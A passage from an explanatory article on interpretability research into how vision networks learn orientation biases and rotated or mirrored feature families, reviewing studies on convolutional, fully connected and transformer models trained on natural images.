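The photographs themselves are a larger problem. Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than oblique ones in both natural and human-made scenes, according to image statistics in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, a study of human vision. Whole photographs are even less symmetric under rotation, since the sky is usually at the top and animals are usually upright.

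Small parts of photographs are probably closer to rotationally symmetric than whole objects are. For example, the outline of an upright dog contains curves facing in every direction. This would explain why rotated copies of features are common in the early layers of InceptionV1, where units respond to small regions, and rarer in later layers, where units respond to larger parts of objects.

### Training on rotated photographs

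If a network's preferred angles come from its training images, rotating all the images should rotate the preferences. Henderson and Serences (2021) tested this in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, using VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of trained weights. They made three versions of ImageNet, each with all its photographs rotated by the same angle (0, 22.5 or 45 degrees), and trained four networks on each version. They hid the corners and borders with a soft circular mask so that the square frame gave no cue to which way was up.

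To measure how well a layer distinguishes similar angles, they used Fisher information:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)} ,$$

where $f_i(\theta)$ is the average response of unit $i$ to images with orientation $\theta$, $f_i'(\theta)$ is its slope and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of the response. A unit contributes most where its response changes steeply with angle and varies little between images. The test images were photographs filtered to keep only a narrow range of orientations, with the phases of their waves randomised.

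In each group of networks, Fisher information was highest near the angles that were most common in the training images. The networks also had a surplus of units narrowly tuned to those angles. The bias therefore rotated with the training images. It emerged early in training, appeared in the middle layers and grew stronger in deeper ones. Henderson and Serences caution, however, that the pattern across layers may depend on the test images.

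Pellegrini and Biroli obtained a similar result without convolution. When they rotated the training images for their pruned fully connected network, its preferred directions rotated too. Orientation preferences can therefore come from the images whether or not the network shares weights.

However, the pixel grid also has some effect. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured sensitivity to orientation as the squared change in a layer's responses when a Gabor pattern turns slightly. Two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet, were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical. Untrained networks did not show this bias, and shuffling the trained weights removed it.

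When Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, sensitivity to oblique angles rose, but some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones remained. They traced one source of this to pooling, a step that combines the responses of neighbouring units. If the pooled regions overlap on a rectangular grid, the layer becomes more sensitive to horizontal and vertical angles. Because of the cost, they did not retrain the transformer, so its bias has not been tested in a comparable way.

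### Common angles are learned first

The usual explanation for such a bias is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited resources should devote more of them to common inputs. In one version of this theory, Fisher information is proportional to the square of how often an angle occurs, so an angle that is twice as common gets four times as much Fisher information.

Benjamin and colleagues argue that gradient descent produces a similar bias even when resources are not limited. Their simplest example is a linear network that learns to reproduce its input, $\hat x = Wx$. A perfect solution exists, in which $W$ is the identity matrix and the network is equally sensitive to every pattern. If a single-layer network starts with weights of zero, its sensitivity to a principal component with variance $\lambda_i$ after training time $t$ is

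$$s_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

in suitable units of time. Suppose one component has variance 4 and another has variance 1.

| Training time | Sensitivity, variance 4 | Sensitivity, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The network learns both components eventually, but it learns the one with the larger variance sooner. If training stops early, a bias remains.

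In a classifier, the speed of learning also depends on how well a feature predicts the labels, so a network could learn a common feature quickly only because it is more useful. To separate frequency from usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer network to estimate the angle of a striped pattern. The most common angle appeared three times as often as the rarest. They corrupted more of the labels at common angles, so that the training set contained the same total information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

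They also found a bias towards common colours in a network trained on ImageNet. When they shifted the hue of every pixel by 90 degrees and retrained the network, the bias shifted too. This result is useful because the pixel grid has no obvious effect on hue.

The mathematical analysis covers only linear networks, and Benjamin and colleagues warn that it can't identify exactly which features a nonlinear network learns first. If the tendency carries over to nonlinear networks, a network trained on photographs, where angles are unevenly mixed, would still learn the oblique members of a family if they help with the task, though it would learn them later and respond to them less sharply. Neither sensitivity nor Fisher information shows whether units tuned to different angles have matching filters.

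### Mirror images

Left-right mirroring fits the symmetry argument better than rotation does. It maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself, and a dog in a mirrored photograph is still upright. Many training procedures also include flip augmentation, which mirrors each photograph with probability one half, so the original and mirrored versions are equally likely to appear.

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found many mirrored pairs, including detectors for dog snouts facing left and right and for S-shaped curves. In another pair, one unit responds to a person to the left of an animal and the other to a person to the right. The weights into these two units are also mirrored, with human detectors exciting each unit on one side and inhibiting it on the other. Detectors for dog heads facing left and right feed into a unit that responds to both.

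These mirrored pairs could come from flip augmentation or from the natural symmetry of photographs. One could separate the two causes by training the same network with and without flips and counting the pairs in each version.

The networks of Henderson and Serences provide indirect evidence because they were trained without flips. In photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees, the most common orientations are about 22.5 and 112.5 degrees from vertical, measured in the direction of the rotation. Their mirror images are at 157.5 and 67.5 degrees. Flip augmentation would have made all four angles common. The networks distinguished angles best near the two common orientations, so their sensitivity was not mirror-symmetric. A convolutional network therefore does not automatically treat mirrored features alike. Rotating the photographs by 45 degrees avoids this complication, because the two common orientations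 are then mirror images of each other.

Shahverdi and colleagues looked for mirrored pairs in small, fully connected networks with four layers. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, using random crops reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, random flips and changes of colour. Some networks learned to classify the images and others to reproduce them. In the second half of training, they penalised the classifiers for responding differently to an image and its mirror image, and the other networks for failing to mirror their output when the input was mirrored.

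They then sorted the 64 first-layer filters of each network. In networks whose first layer used the hyperbolic tangent, most filters were either symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with the signs of its weights reversed. The theorem predicts both kinds of copy, because with this activation function, reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias only reverses the sign of its output. Networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, learned many pairs of filters that were negatives of each other but not mirrored. Such pairs can cancel the activation function's nonlinearity, and they were most common in the network that reproduced images.

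These experiments show that one fully connected network trained on photographs can contain filters that are transformed copies of each other without weight sharing. The mirror image of a filter tilted 30 degrees to the right is tilted 30 degrees to the left, so mirrored pairs can form part of an oriented feature family. However, Shahverdi and colleagues sorted the filters by symmetry and did not measure their orientation. The penalty also directly favored symmetric outputs, and they report no comparison with networks trained without flips.

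### Later layers without convolution

Outside convolutional networks, curve detectors are harder to look for than edge filters because they combine the responses of earlier units. One approach is to measure how a layer's activity changes when the image rotates. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) did this for two small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. One was fully connected and the other convolutional. Each artificial 64 by 64 pixel image had one of eight simple shapes in each quadrant, and the training set included random quarter turns.

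If $h(x)$ is the list of 256 activities in the middle layer, Erdogan and Lucic looked for a single matrix $M$ such that

$$h(g^p\cdot x) \approx M^p\,h(x),$$

where $g^p$ means $p$ quarter turns and $M^p$ means applying the matrix $p$ times. For both networks, the matrix explained about 98.7% of the variance in the activities for rotated images. Assuming that the activities did not change at all explained 49% for the fully connected network and 5% for the convolutional one.

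The middle layer of the fully connected network therefore changes in an orderly way when an image rotates, but this doesn't imply that the layer contains rotated copies of units. If the layer consisted of complete families, $M$ could move each unit's activity to its rotated partner. But Erdogan and Lucic allowed $M$ to mix all 256 activities freely, and such a matrix can exist even when the filters have no structure.

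Their dataset makes this especially likely. Counting orientations, there are 28 versions of the shapes, and each can appear in four quarters, so every image is a sum of four pictures drawn from a set of 112. If a purely linear layer $h = Wx$ can distinguish all combinations of these pictures, then

$$M = W P\, W^{-1}$$

predicts the rotated activities perfectly, where $P$ rotates the image by a quarter turn and $W^{-1}$ recovers the image from the activities. A layer of 256 random filters would almost certainly meet this condition. The real encoder is not linear, since it has an activation function between its two layers, so the good fit is still a finding about the trained network. It does not show that the network contains counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors.

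The evidence from attention is also limited. Shahverdi and colleagues replaced the first layer of their image-reproducing network with a patch embedding and an eight-head self-attention layer. When they mirrored the input image, most heads' attention patterns were approximately mirrored, and two heads also swapped patterns. Those two heads form a mirrored pair, but the network was trained with the same flips and penalty as the fully connected networks, and its patch embedding shared weights across the image.

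Later layers of the vision transformer that Benjamin and colleagues examined were also more sensitive to some angles than others. Information about orientation therefore reaches those layers, but it's still unclear whether different units respond to the same feature at different angles. Researchers could check this in a transformer or a fully connected network with the rotation test that Cammarata and colleagues used on InceptionV1's curve detectors.
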